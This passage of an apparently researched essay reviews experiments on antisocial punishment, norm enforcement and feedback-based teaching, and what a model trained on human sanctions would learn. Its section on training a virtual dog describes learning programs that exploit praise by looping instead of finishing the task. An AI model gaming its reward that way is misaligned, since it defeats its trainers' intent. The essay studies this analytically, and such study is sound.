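Two further studies replicated the result and ruled out the possibility that students thought the generous member was confused or unpredictable. In a fourth, Parks and Stone asked students for their reasons. Nearly two-thirds of the answers were about comparison, such as "He makes us all look bad." About a third concerned deviance. One student, for example, said the behaviour would have been fine if someone else in the group had done the same. A few students suspected that the generous member was planning to take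 more later.

These answers are the most direct evidence that both motives exist, but people were describing a fictitious group member and gave up nothing by answering. WSU News, the university's own news service, reports that a majority did not want to work with the unselfish member again. Neither figure measures how much anyone would pay to remove such a person.

In Irwin and Horne's *A normative explanation of antisocial punishment* (2013), participants had to spend points to punish. Newswise's *Big Givers Get Punished for Being Nonconformists, Baylor Study Shows* describes the design. The 310 participants each had 100 points and believed they were in a group of six, whose contributions the experimenters would double and divide equally. The other members were simulated and gave 50 on average, except the last, who gave either 10 or 90. Both amounts are 40 points from the norm, but compared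 with a contribution of 50, giving 90 left each of the other members with 13.3 more points, and giving 10 left them with 13.3 fewer. Participants could spend one point to take three from the deviant member, and they rated from 1 to 9 how much they wanted each member to stay.

Participants rejected both free riders and unusually generous members, and some paid to punish the generous ones. Irwin and Horne found that a descriptive norm encouraged punishment of generous members but not of free riders. Similarly, Bone and colleagues found that observers fined selfishness just as often when it was rare as when it was common. People seem to punish someone who harms them even without a norm, but a norm gives them a reason to punish someone who helps them.

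But a norm of 50 also sharpens the comparison, because a participant who gave 50 to match everyone else looks stingy beside someone who gave 90. The experiment therefore cannot separate dislike of deviance from discomfort at being shown up, and Irwin mentions that the big giver may have made the others look or feel bad. He also suspects that the benefits of a very large contribution would eventually outweigh the wish to punish it. If so, punishment would fall again for the largest contributions, where the rivalry explanation predicts a peak.

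### Whether punishment follows the majority

Li, Molleman and van Dolder (2021), in *Do descriptive social norms drive peer punishment?*, isolated deviance more cleanly, though only for selfish acts. They paired 999 Americans in a two-person game. If both cooperated, each earned 18 points. If only one did, the defector earned 25 and the cooperator 9. Participants could then give up as many as ten points to punish a partner who had defected, and each point given up took three from the partner. They could not punish a partner who had cooperated.

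In one experiment, 498 participants decided how harshly to punish for each of eleven possible levels of cooperation in a reference group. The people in that group had played earlier and their choices had no effect on anyone's pay, so the harm and the earnings gap were the same in every case and only the norm changed. Of the 64% who punished at all, 33.7% punished more as cooperation became more common, 30.2% punished the same regardless, and 19.5% punished less. Participants whose punishment rose with cooperation assigned 1.6 points when almost nobody in the reference group cooperated and 6.3 when almost everybody did. But they made up only about a fifth of all participants, and the effect on average punishment was small.

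In the other experiment, 501 participants saw how severely the reference group had punished, instead of how much it had cooperated. Of the 55% who punished, 45.5% punished more when others had punished more, and their punishment rose from 0.8 points to 6.5. Many matched the others' average exactly. This is a concern for anyone who trains a model on sanctions that people can see, because if many voters copy earlier ones, a hundred downvotes may reflect far fewer than a hundred independent judgements.

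Participants made all these choices side by side, which can encourage people to vary their answers more than they would in a live dispute. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that people who adjust their cooperation to others under this method also do so when they respond directly. The experiments do not show whether the same people would punish a generous partner for being unusual.

### Competition to be chosen

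The best test of whether rivalry for standing drives this punishment compares groups with and without an observer. In *Why hate the good guy?*, Pleasant and Barclay (2018) had groups of four play a public goods game in which every dollar in the pot doubled. After each round, players could anonymously pay $1 to take $3 away from another player. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *“You’re Making Us Look Bad!” Why the Best Cooperators Sometimes Get Punished*, half the groups played five rounds without an observer. In the other half, an observer watched and chose one player each round for a second game in which that player could earn more. People prefer generous partners, so a stingy player could compete to be chosen by giving more or by making the generous players give less.

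Players punished cooperators more when they were competing to be chosen by an observer. Contributions rose over the five rounds only in groups without an observer. Pleasant and Barclay report that differences in contributions, punishment of free riders or confusion about the rules do not explain the extra punishment. They connect it to do-gooder derogation, a term the psychologists Minson and Monin use for disparaging people whose good conduct feels like a reproach. Such criticism might have the same purpose as the fines, although it can occur without a prize or an observer. Pleasant and Barclay also expect people to attack cooperators more subtly when others can see who is responsible, a restraint that anonymous fines and downvotes remove.

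Rivalry for standing is a weaker explanation when nobody is choosing a partner. Bryson, Mitchell and Powers reanalysed the sixteen-city data in *Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* and found that antisocial punishment was not always aimed at the top contributor. Sometimes the lowest contributor punished the second lowest, perhaps to make them contribute more. Cities where more students gave all 20 tokens in the first round had less antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.62), and so did groups that contained someone who gave everything, whereas rivalry predicts more punishment in both cases. The comparison between cities is ambiguous, however, because students who expect to be punished for generosity may give less from the start.

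Bryson and colleagues still favour status as the ultimate explanation. In their simulations of evolving populations, antisocial punishment never spread unless it benefited the punisher. This supports the need for some benefit, but their suggestion that the benefit is dominance within the group is a hypothesis. Overall, the evidence suggests that people attack generous rivals when they can gain from it, but that this does not explain antisocial punishment well in general.

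### Revenge and relative wealth

Revenge explained only some of the antisocial punishment in the sixteen cities. Sylwester, Herrmann and Bryson (2013) point out in *Homo homini lupus?* that some players there punished cooperators in the first round, when they had nothing to avenge.

Sylwester and colleagues review better tests, in which players could identify their punishers. Denant-Boemont and colleagues added a second punishment stage to each round. When players learned how others had been treated but not who had punished them, above-average contributors received less punishment the more they gave. When players could strike back at their punishers, giving more no longer reduced punishment, and contributions fell. In a similar experiment, Nikiforakis let players use the second stage only to punish those who had just punished them. Cooperation dropped sharply, as did punishment of free riders,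 but cooperators were punished about as often as in the ordinary game. Revenge thus mainly deterred people from punishing free riders.

Some antisocial punishers may simply want to be richer than the others. If so, they should stop when a fine costs them as much as it costs the target, because it no longer improves their relative position. Antisocial punishment did disappear at equal cost in a Swiss experiment by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, but in Egas and Riedl's study of Dutch speakers it only fell. There, it made up 28% of all punishments when a fine cost the target three times as much as the punisher, 18.5% and 22.3% in two versions with equal costs, and 13% when the punisher paid three times as much as the target. Rivalry over money cannot explain the 13%, because each of those fines cost the punisher more than the target.

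Masclet and colleagues tested reprimands that cost neither side money. Players still reprimanded low contributors but no longer targeted high ones. Sylwester and colleagues take this to suggest that antisocial punishers want to reduce other people's earnings, not change their behaviour. But AI developers can't assume that costless disapproval will always spare the generous, because students in Parks and Stone's study wanted to expel the generous member, even though expulsion is not a fine.

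Dislike of unequal earnings explains the punishment of free riders better than the punishment of cooperators. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, cooperators who punished regardless of what others did assigned eight points more often than any other number. Eight points cut a defector's earnings from 25 to 1 and the punisher's from 9 to 1, leaving them equal. Anger does not easily explain that precision. On the other hand, when Houser and Xiao let people pay a flat $1 to deduct any amount from someone who had divided money between the two of them, two-thirds of those who punished took more than equality required.

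*Inequality aversion and prosocial punishment* (Andersson, Testori and Lo Iacono, 2026) tested whether people punish to reduce inequality. Its 320 participants, in Nice, played one round in groups of four. In some groups everyone started with 240 units, and in others the four members started with 43, 146, 251 and 520. In half the groups, a tax redistributed earnings before anyone could punish. If people punish to reduce inequality, they should punish less after redistribution.

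Andersson and colleagues' preregistered predictions failed. Participants whose choices in a separate task showed more inequality aversion did not punish low contributors more, and redistribution did not reduce punishment overall. A later exploratory analysis found that, in unequal groups without redistribution, a low contributor with 100 more units received 3.1 more punishment points, even after controlling for how much the target had contributed. With redistribution, the difference was 0.7 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Because the researchers found this only after the planned tests had failed, it is best treated as a lead for further experiments. The study also counted only punishment of below-average contributors, so it provides no evidence about why people punish generous ones.

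### The published curves

*Norm Enforcement* (Carpenter and Matthews, 2012) recorded how insiders and outsiders viewed the same contributions. In each session, two groups of four students played one round, and each of the 200 students in the study had 25 units. Players saw what everyone in both groups had contributed. In some versions, they could punish members of the other group, whose contributions didn't affect the punisher's earnings.

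Insiders punished people more the further their contributions were from the average in either direction, though they punished low contributors more than high ones. Where players could punish only within their own group, 13.4% of their spending on punishment went on members who had given at least 20 of their 25 units. Outsiders aimed their punishment at people who gave less than the average, and their punishment kept falling as contributions rose above it, which is close to the pattern expected if punishment tracked harm.

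Carpenter and Matthews conclude that insiders enforce conformity while outsiders promote efficiency. Another reading is that a generous player makes only members of the same group look bad. Both readings fit, since outsiders neither share the group's norm nor look worse by comparison. The outsiders' curve is also based on few punishers. Only 10% of those who could punish the other group did so when it could not punish them, although 30% to 38% did when both groups could punish each other.

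Cheung asked 123 students in groups of three how they would punish each of ten combinations of contributions by the other two, so his curve depends less on who was in a group. About half punished at least once. On average they punished less the more the target gave, and the decline continued, less steeply, above the punisher's own contribution. Low contributors who punished antisocially rarely singled out the more generous player, and they expected to be punished themselves. These results are closer to the flat row in the table than to the row for rivalry for standing.

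Pure harm does not fit the data perfectly either, because Cheung's students punished more when the third player gave more, even with the target's contribution held constant. A dislike of deviance could explain this, since a generous third player raises the average and leaves a low contributor further below it. Inequality aversion could also explain it. In that model, a player who gave more than both others will punish only if α is above 2. If the third player gave more than the punisher, α need only exceed 1 − β/2, because paying for the fine also narrows the punisher's lead over the third player.

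The curves vary across cities. Where Herrmann and colleagues found that students punished high contributors as much as low ones, the curve could be V-shaped or flat, depending on how much students punished those in the middle. None of these curves peaks among the most generous.

### What a model would learn from each motive

Suppose a model's only reward signal is a loss of one point for every deduction point it receives. The model would learn to give everything if the punishers were angry about harm, but it would learn to match the others if the punishers disliked deviance, even if the group's norm only wasted money.

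If the punishers disliked unequal earnings, the model would learn to avoid earning more than they did. In this game, it would do that by giving at least as much as they did, which looks like cooperation. But if the pattern in Andersson and colleagues' unequal groups is real, the model would also learn that the same act is worse when a rich person does it.

If punishers feared being shown up, the model would learn never to contribute more than the people who score it. In the table, these punishers assign no points to contributions of 0, 5 or 10, so the model would have no reason to give anything. If they were competing for standing, the model would learn a narrower version of the same lesson, and might hold back only when it could tell that somebody was choosing a partner. If they were competing for money, they would impose the same penalty whatever the model gave, so it would learn nothing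 about contributing. If they were taking revenge, a model that can punish others would learn to stop doing so, as the players in Nikiforakis's experiment did.

Sanctions from real groups mix these motives, and *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same* (Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues, 2014) argues that the people who punish free riders and those who punish cooperators are not separate groups. In the table, adding the row for unequal earnings to the row for being shown up gives 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, which is the same as the row for deviance. A designer who saw only the totals could not tell one punisher who dislikes deviance from two punishers, one who dislikes unequal earnings and one who dislikes being shown up. An experimenter could separate these cases by raising everyone else's contribution to 15 while the punishers still gave 10. The low point of the deviance curve would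 move to 15, while the low point of the other two combined would stay at 10.

Punishers can care strongly about harm without affecting what the model learns. With one punisher from the harm row and one from the deviance row, the totals are 4, 2.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The free rider is still punished twice as much as the most generous member, but the model does best by giving 10, like everyone else. With two harm punishers for every deviance punisher, it would be indifferent between 10 and 20, and it would learn to give everything only if the ratio were higher. A model scored by Carpenter and Matthews's insiders would therefore probably settle near the group's average, while one scored by their outsiders would still have an incentive to give more.

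## Groups that punish members for refusing to waste money

In the public goods games described so far, each contribution made the group richer, so even players who gave only to match the others helped the group. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017) lowered the return until contributions either left the group no richer or made it poorer, then let players punish each other. Players punished those who kept their money, and contributions rose.

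### A pot that shrinks

At Monash University in Melbourne, 232 students played in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each round, everyone received 30 units, worth A$1.20, and could put up to 20 in the shared pot. In the neutral game, each unit in the pot paid 0.25 to every member, so the group got back exactly what it had put in. In the destructive game, each unit paid 0.2, and a player who contributed *g*ᵢ units earned

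πᵢ = 30 − *g*ᵢ + 0.2 × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + *g*₄).

Each unit contributed costs the giver 0.8 and gives the other three members a total of 0.6, so the group loses 0.2. Everyone ends the round with 30 units if nobody contributes, but with only 26 if everyone contributes 20.

Half the groups could punish. As in the sixteen-city experiment, players paid one unit for each deduction point, which took three units from the target. In the neutral game, contributions averaged 1.6 units without punishment and 5.6 with it. In the destructive game, they averaged 0.7 without punishment and 3.4 with it. Contributions started high in all the groups, then decayed where players could not punish and settled at a higher level where they could. Of the 116 students who could punish, 72% did so at least once. Below-average contributors received an average of 1.20 deduction points per round, and above-average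 contributors received 0.35.

Over the 20 rounds of the destructive game, members of groups with punishment earned 10.8 units (only about 43 Australian cents) less than members of groups without it. This figure seems to exclude the fines, because the extra contributions alone account for all of it (2.7 units a round, times 0.2, times 20 rounds). Groups in the destructive game handed out an average of 39 units of punishment in the first 19 rounds. A few very punitive groups raised that average, as the median was 12 and the maximum 277. If these units are deduction points, each destroyed four units of earnings, and the average member lost another 39 units to punishment.

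### Why players punished

Players could not easily take revenge, because they did not learn who had punished them and everyone's identifier changed each round. When Abbink and colleagues asked players afterwards why they had punished others, they mostly mentioned fairness or wanting to raise contributions.

In this game, a player who gives nothing instead of 20 units saves 16 and leaves each of the other three players 4 units poorer. Punishing that player is therefore consistent with anger at harm, if harm means damage to others. But when everyone contributes, each member gives up more than the others' contributions bring in.

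Abbink and colleagues also consider extortion. In the destructive game, a fifth of every contribution goes to the punisher, so a punisher who spends one unit recovers it if the target gives five more units in the next round. The experiment did not include a version in which contributed money disappeared, which would have shown whether people enforce a rule that benefits nobody.

In a second experiment, 115 participants read the instructions for the destructive game and rated how appropriate each possible contribution was. They could earn an extra $10 by matching the most common answer, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed. More than half rated giving nothing as very inappropriate. For every amount above nine units, half rated it at least somewhat appropriate. Most participants expected others to disapprove of giving nothing, the choice that would have left the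 group richest.

Some participants also saw what a real group had done in its first 19 rounds. Among the 30 who saw groups with punishment, those who saw more of it rated giving nothing as less appropriate (rank correlation −0.665). Abbink and colleagues take this as a sign that punishment keeps the norm stable. However, the 30 people saw only 15 different histories, two people to each. Groups that punished more may also have contributed more, in which case the participants could have inferred the norm from the contributions.

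The norm may also weaken over time. Participants who had seen a group's history were more accepting of giving nothing in the last round than other participants were of giving nothing in the first, but the difference was reliable only for groups without punishment. Abbink and colleagues leave open how long a destructive norm would last.

Abbink and colleagues also can't rule out that some players had an unconditional moral commitment to generosity, one that did not depend on others' approval. Players following a social norm should stop contributing once they learn that the others no longer expect it, while those with a moral commitment might continue. Abbink and colleagues think both motives were probably involved, with the committed players setting an example that the others followed.

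Abbink and colleagues compare contributing in this game to exchanging Christmas presents, which is both generous and inefficient. *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions* suggests that such customs persist because following them is an investment in social relations that brings later benefits, such as trust. If so, a custom that looks wasteful in a single game could be worthwhile over a longer period. That defence is less plausible for another of their examples, the "honour killing" of rape victims.

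### When a rule is stable

Abbink and colleagues were testing an idea that Raihani and Bshary trace to Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. If *p* is the chance of being punished for breaking a rule, *F* the size of the fine and *c* the cost of complying, then complying pays when

*p* × *F* > *c*.

Punishment can sustain a rule when the expected fine exceeds what compliance costs the individual, whether the rule helps the group, harms it or makes no difference.

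In the destructive game, contributing a unit costs the giver 0.8, and each deduction point takes three units from the member who receives it. A member therefore does better by contributing if the rest of the group assigns more than 0.27 extra points for each unit withheld. Contributing all 20 units costs 16, so giving nothing is the worse choice only if the other three members assign at least six extra points between them. The threshold in the sixteen-city game was 0.2, so enforcing the wasteful rule takes only a third more punishment than enforcing the useful one. Harm to other members doesn't affect the threshold. It would still be 0.27 if each contributed unit also destroyed ten units belonging to every other member, as long as the giver's own cost stayed at 0.8.

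In Abbink and colleagues' experiment, below-average contributors received 0.85 more punishment points than above-average ones, which cost them about 2.6 units. Avoiding that fine would justify contributing about three extra units in the destructive game, far fewer than 20. This estimate is rough because the punishment figures combine the neutral and destructive games, and most players gave either very little or a lot.

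Punishing also costs money, so the theory has to explain why anyone does it. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) describes two models by Boyd and Richerson. In one, punishers fine only free riders, and punishing survives if the extra contributions repay the punisher. In the other, punishers also fine members who follow the rule but fail to punish those who break it. Members then punish for the same reason they comply, to avoid a fine, and any behaviour can become stable.

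Krasnow and colleagues question whether real people punish those who fail to punish. In their simulations, cooperation evolves without assuming that they do, but the agents cannot punish cooperators, so the results provide little evidence about harmful rules. Players in Abbink and colleagues' study could not single out members who had failed to punish, because they did not know who had punished whom. Most of them punished anyway, so people can enforce a wasteful rule without facing fines for failing to punish, at least for 20 rounds.

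If punishment can sustain any rule, something else must explain why so many human groups have useful ones. In *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) argue that groups with better rules displace or absorb the others. One of their examples is the Nuer, cattle keepers in southern Sudan, whose marriage payments helped hold together larger tribes than those of the neighbouring Dinka. The Nuer could field larger forces and expanded into Dinka territory in the 19th and early 20th centuries. This kind of competition removes rules that weaken a group, but it can take generations, and it does not remove rules that harm outsiders. A model trained on one group's sanctions would learn whatever rule the group was enforcing at the time.

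People do not respond to fines exactly as the condition predicts. In *Deviant or Wrong?* (Bicchieri, Dimant and Xiao, 2018), 418 participants played a game in which an investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the investor could ask for half of it back. In some versions, trustees who were asked for half and returned less lost 5 units. Returning half cost them either 6 or 12 units, so keeping the money and paying the fine was always cheaper.

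Neither the fine alone nor telling participants that most people thought trustees should return half significantly raised returns. Combining the two did, but only when returning half cost 6 units. Telling participants that most trustees had returned half did not make the fine effective, and the combination lowered returns when returning half cost 12 units. Bicchieri and colleagues conclude that people find it more acceptable to punish someone for doing what is considered wrong than for doing what is uncommon. Most of Abbink and colleagues' participants expected others to think the wasteful rule was right, and a rule that people think is right may therefore need less punishment than the condition implies.

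### Enforcing a norm one privately rejects

In their second experiment, Abbink and colleagues paid participants to predict the most common answer, so they could not distinguish a group that approves of contributing from one whose members only think the others approve. People may enforce the norm in either case. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, argue that people who conformed under pressure may punish dissenters to look sincere.

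They tested this with a wine tasting. Each of 52 students rated three cups of non-alcoholic wine, A, B and C, believing that five other students were doing the same. All three wines came from the same bottle, but the experimenters had added vinegar to C. The other tasters were simulated. Four of them rated the wines before the student did, praising A and ranking B at or near the bottom, mostly below C. The fifth went after the student and gave A and B the same high rating. Everyone then graded each other's tasting ability. Half the students believed that their grades would be public, and the other half believed that nobody would see them.

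Just over half the students went along with the majority and rated B below the identical A. These students graded the four tasters in the majority above the lone dissenter when their grades were public, but favoured the dissenter when the grades were private. The other students favoured the dissenter in both conditions.

A second experiment, with 76 students, replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless text by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the experimenters attributed to a Harvard philosopher. On a scale where A is 4 and D is 1, students gave it an average of 1.56 in private and 2.73 after seeing four others praise it. Those who joined in the praise again graded the dissenter lower than the others in public, but about the same in private.

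The wine experiment had only about 27 conformers across its two conditions, so the similar result in the second experiment matters. Willer and colleagues also inferred private beliefs from anonymous ratings rather than asking students whether they were pretending. In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated majority praised the vinegary wine and the students refused to go along, so weak social pressure may produce conformity only when people are somewhat unsure of the right answer. Students also gave up nothing by grading the dissenter down, and Willer and colleagues expect false enforcement to be less common when it requires a sacrifice. A downvote takes almost no effort, so online sanctions may be more vulnerable to false enforcement than laboratory fines.

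False enforcement helps the enforcer only if others believe it. In a third experiment, 45 students guessed how highly a person who had publicly praised the Sokal text privately rated it. They guessed 7.7 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the text a low competence rating, and 6.3 if the person had rated the critic no lower than anyone else. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2019), in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, object that audiences are often alert to the possibility that an enforcer is hiding something. That would limit how often false enforcement helps the enforcer, but a training procedure that only counts sanctions counts sincere and false ones alike.

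Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) explored how far this process could spread using a computer model called *The Emperor's Dilemma*, after the story in which everyone admires a naked emperor's clothes. Nearly all the simulated agents oppose a norm that a few fanatics support. Each agent would rather nobody followed the norm, but is better off conforming and enforcing it if everyone else does. A few fanatics can start a cascade that spreads the norm to the whole population, though not when every agent is connected to every other. The norm collapsed when agents could come to believe in the norm they were following, possibly because sincere believers don't need to prove their sincerity.

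Public sanctions can also reflect a norm that most members no longer support. In *Living a Lie*, Duffy and Lafky (2018) studied people who hide a minority opinion to fit in. They found that people's ignorance of each other's views still matters after most of them have come to share that opinion.

Collecting sanctions in private would remove the incentive to look sincere, but also the restraint that publicity puts on attacks against generous members.

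### Training on unanimous sanctions

Suppose a learning program joins the destructive game. The other three members each give 20 units and assign two deduction points to anyone who gives less. If the program gives 20, it ends the round with 26 units. If it gives nothing, it has 42 from the pot and the units it kept, loses 18 to fines and ends with 24. It will learn to give 20, and it would learn the same thing if its only reward were minus one for each deduction point.

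The three punishers never disagree or make errors, so a reward model trained on their sanctions could predict every one. Unlike the mixed groups discussed earlier, this group has no dissenters whose sanctions a designer could weight more heavily. If the members were false enforcers, all three might privately prefer the program to keep its money, and the fines would be the same.

Moving the program to a group whose members give nothing would show whether it had learned to match its neighbours or to benefit others. A program that had learned to benefit others would make its group richer in Fehr and Gächter's game, but in the destructive game it would turn 20 units into 16. A designer could discover this waste by comparing the group's earnings with those of a group that contributes nothing, but a record of sanctions does not include earnings.

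## What people mean when they use punishment to teach

The learners described so far add up their tokens and fines and choose whatever gives the best total. People who reward and punish often have a different kind of learner in mind. Parents who give a two-year-old sweets for using the toilet want the child to conclude that using the toilet is right, not that it is a good way to get sweets. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested which of these lessons people's feedback would teach.

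### Training a virtual dog

Participants had to teach a cartoon dog to walk home on a grid of nine tiles. The four-step path ran up the left side and along the top to the house in the top right corner. The other four tiles were a garden, which the dog had to avoid. After each step, participants responded with a slider that ran from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

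A learner that maximises reward values a step by the feedback it brings now and later,

*f*₁ + γ*f*₂ + γ²*f*₃ + …,

where each *f* is the feedback for one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later feedback counts. A learner that treats feedback as a message instead estimates which route the teacher has in mind:

P(route | feedback) ∝ P(route) × P(*f*₁ | route) × P(*f*₂ | route) × …

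It takes praise as evidence that a step belongs to the route, and has no reason to go back for more.

To teach the reward-maximiser, a teacher must make sure that no round trip earns a net reward. Suppose the teacher praises every correct step, scolds every wrong one and gives treats at the house. Walking straight home earns three praises and the treats, 2.5 in total. But the dog can also go up the path, turn down through the garden and step back onto the path where it started. The teacher praises four steps of that loop, including the one out of the garden, and scolds two, so the loop earns +1. A dog that makes the loop once and then goes home earns 3.5, and if the day never ends, it has no reason to go home.

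In the first experiment, 39 people judged every possible step, each taken by a different dog. When scored by their own estimates of what a dog would enjoy, the feedback from 36 of them contained at least one loop with a net positive reward. The six-step loop through the garden earned an average of +1.20. Fifteen people graded steps as correct or incorrect, while 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a dog could collect praise by walking back and forth. Loops with a net positive reward were about as common when Ho and colleagues labelled the slider only with physical treatment (36 of 40 people) or only with words (35 of 40).

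In a follow-up, participants watched one dog improve over several days and kept praising correct steps even after it knew the way. After two perfect days, the garden loop still earned +0.67. In another version with seven perfect days, the loop's average value was no longer reliably above zero, but participants still gave about 0.43 for correct steps.

Ho and colleagues then let 540 people train learning programs that responded to their feedback. Every type of program learned to stay on the path. Those that treated feedback as a message also learned to enter the house, but most of those that maximised it kept collecting praise outside. The people training these programs did not reduce their praise in response, and some slightly increased it. Every type of program could learn the task, since all of them succeeded when simulated teachers rewarded only reaching the house and punished detours.

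The programs that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach. A more capable learner would make this problem worse, because the teachers wrongly assumed that the learner wanted to know what they meant.

These were short sessions with imaginary dogs and, in one version, an imaginary child, so they do not show what group members intend when they fine each other. The public goods game cannot show this either, because a contribution is a single choice, and Ho and colleagues point out that the two kinds of learner behave alike when the task is a single choice. Some evidence suggests that people think of punishment as a message more generally. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates disapproval to work as well as a harmful one. That would fit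 Alsobay and colleagues' finding that the size of a fine had no clear effect on how well punishment worked.

### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

People also judge an act against what the same individual did before. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues showed participants a dog that took a poor, mediocre or good route twice, and then had every dog take the mediocre route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave the first step of that route an average of +9.8 if the dog's earlier route was poor, −18.3 if it was mediocre and −10.8 if it was good. The step was identical each time, so neither its harm nor its rarity among dogs can explain the difference.

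A model trained on a pooled record of such feedback would not learn this. With equal numbers of the three kinds of dog, feedback on the step would average −6.4, so the model would learn that the step was bad, even for a dog that had been trampling the flowers.

MacGlashan and colleagues represent this kind of feedback with the advantage function,

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*),

where Q is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and V is the value of what the learner usually does there. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. The middle one has an advantage of almost +5 for a learner that nearly always picks the worst, and almost −5 for one that nearly always picks the best. As a learner adopts an action, its advantage shrinks to zero, so a good teacher's praise should fade.

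Their algorithm, COACH, uses each piece of feedback to make the recent action more or less likely, instead of treating it as income to accumulate. It changes the learner's settings θ by

Δθ = α × *f* × ∇π(*s*, *a*) / π(*s*, *a*),

where π is the probability of the action, ∇π is the direction that raises it fastest and α is the size of the adjustment. MacGlashan and colleagues used a real-time version to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours.

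*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw pixels in the video game Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues showed in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that the original COACH can settle on poor behaviour because it ignores how much a task discounts later rewards. They proved that a modified version converges whether trainers report immediate rewards, mark actions right or wrong, or judge them against recent behaviour. The proof assumes that trainers are consistent, but Ho and colleagues' participants were not entirely consistent. Their praise for a dog that always got it right faded but never reached the zero that the advantage function predicts.

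The 2026 review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* still treats the difference between human feedback and ordinary reward as the central insight of this line of work. But the practical evidence is mixed. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) cites work that got better results on difficult visual tasks by using people's live ratings directly as rewards.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates a similar puzzle about why treating people's preferences as judgements of reward often works, even though the preferences fit regret better. Regret is how far each choice fell short of the best one available. Part of the reason is that when feedback measures only this shortfall, the best action scores zero and all others score less, so an agent can't build up a positive score by repeating a loop of actions. It could do so if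 the feedback praised improvement, because those scores can rise above zero.

### Learning about the act and the punisher

Someone who treats a penalty as a message also has to decide whether to believe it. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, studied this with invented societies where an authority catches someone in an act such as "daxing" and responds with harsh punishment, mild punishment or none. Participants rated how wrong the act was and how just, biased and selfish the authority was, before and after learning of the response.

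In Radkani and colleagues' model, observers assume that an authority weighs three things when choosing a response *p*. Leaving out two scaling constants, the value of a response is

U(*p*) = α_target × U_target + α_justice × U_justice + α_self × U_self.

U_target is the damage to the person punished, U_justice is how well the response fits the wrongness of the act, and U_self is what the authority gains or loses. The weights α represent the authority's motives. For instance, a negative α_target represents a wish to hurt the target. The chance of a response is proportional to exp(β × U(*p*)), where a higher β means a more consistent authority. Observers infer the combination of wrongness and motives that best explains the response.

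In the first study, 358 participants rated how wrong an act was on a seven-point scale. When people knew nothing about the act but had heard that the authority cared about justice, they rated the act 1.28 points more wrong after a punishment than after no response. The difference was 0.59 points smaller if they had heard that the authority did not particularly care about justice. When participants already believed the act was harmless, punishment mostly changed their view of the authority, who seemed biased and less just.

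A second study, with 535 participants, varied whether the authority was the target's ally, competitor or neither. People learned more about the act when an ally punished it or a competitor didn't, because neither response was expected given the relationship. This effect was reliable when participants knew nothing else about the authority, but narrowly missed significance when they had heard that the authority was just.

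Observers can still disagree after seeing the same act punished repeatedly. In a fourth study, one group believed at the start that daxing was wrong and another that it was harmless. After both had seen the authority punish it harshly four times, their ratings of the act were still 2.0 points apart, and their ratings of the authority's sense of justice had moved 1.7 points apart. Reward models that start with different assumptions can also keep disagreeing after seeing the same punishments.

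All the punishers in these studies were authorities, and Radkani and colleagues leave the comparison with peers to future work. The studies also don't separate harm from deviance, because the scenarios made an act seem wrong or innocent by describing both how harmful and how common it was. The experiments show that people infer "wrongness" from punishment, but not whether they would infer that a punished act had hurt anyone or merely that it was unusual.

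### The same penalty from a rival

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the identity of a punisher can matter. An observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an unfamiliar act was wrong, meaning here that it harmed someone. The observer also knows how often each kind of member penalises wrong and innocent acts by this particular person. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a penalty is

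P(wrong | penalty) = 0.2 × P(penalty | wrong) / [0.2 × P(penalty | wrong) + 0.8 × P(penalty | innocent)].

| Who is judging | Chance of a penalty if the act was wrong | Chance if it was innocent | Belief that it was wrong after a penalty | Belief after no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested member | 80% | 10% | 67% | 5% |
| Known rival | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Close ally | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

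A penalty from the disinterested member raises the observer's belief that the act was wrong from 20% to 67%, but the same penalty from the rival raises it only to 28%. The rival is more likely to punish a wrong act than anyone else is, but it also punishes most innocent ones. Because the rival punishes so readily, the observer learns more from its silence than from the disinterested member's, as Radkani and colleagues found with competitors.

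An observer who knows whether an act was wrong can also use the penalty to infer the punisher's motive. Suppose the punisher is equally likely to be a rival or a disinterested member. If the observer knows the act was innocent, a penalty raises the chance that the punisher is a rival from 50% to 86%. If the observer knows it was wrong, the chance rises only to 54%, because almost anyone would have punished it.

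If the penalty is anonymous and the judge was again equally likely to be a rival or a disinterested member, the observer's belief that the act was wrong rises to 38%, whoever imposed the penalty. That is too high if a rival imposed it and much too low if a disinterested member did. Rivals would impose 74% of the penalties in such a group because they punish so readily.

Adding more penalties does not solve this. Ten penalties from rivals would raise the belief to 96% if each were an independent judgement, but rivals who punish everything this person does provide almost no evidence.

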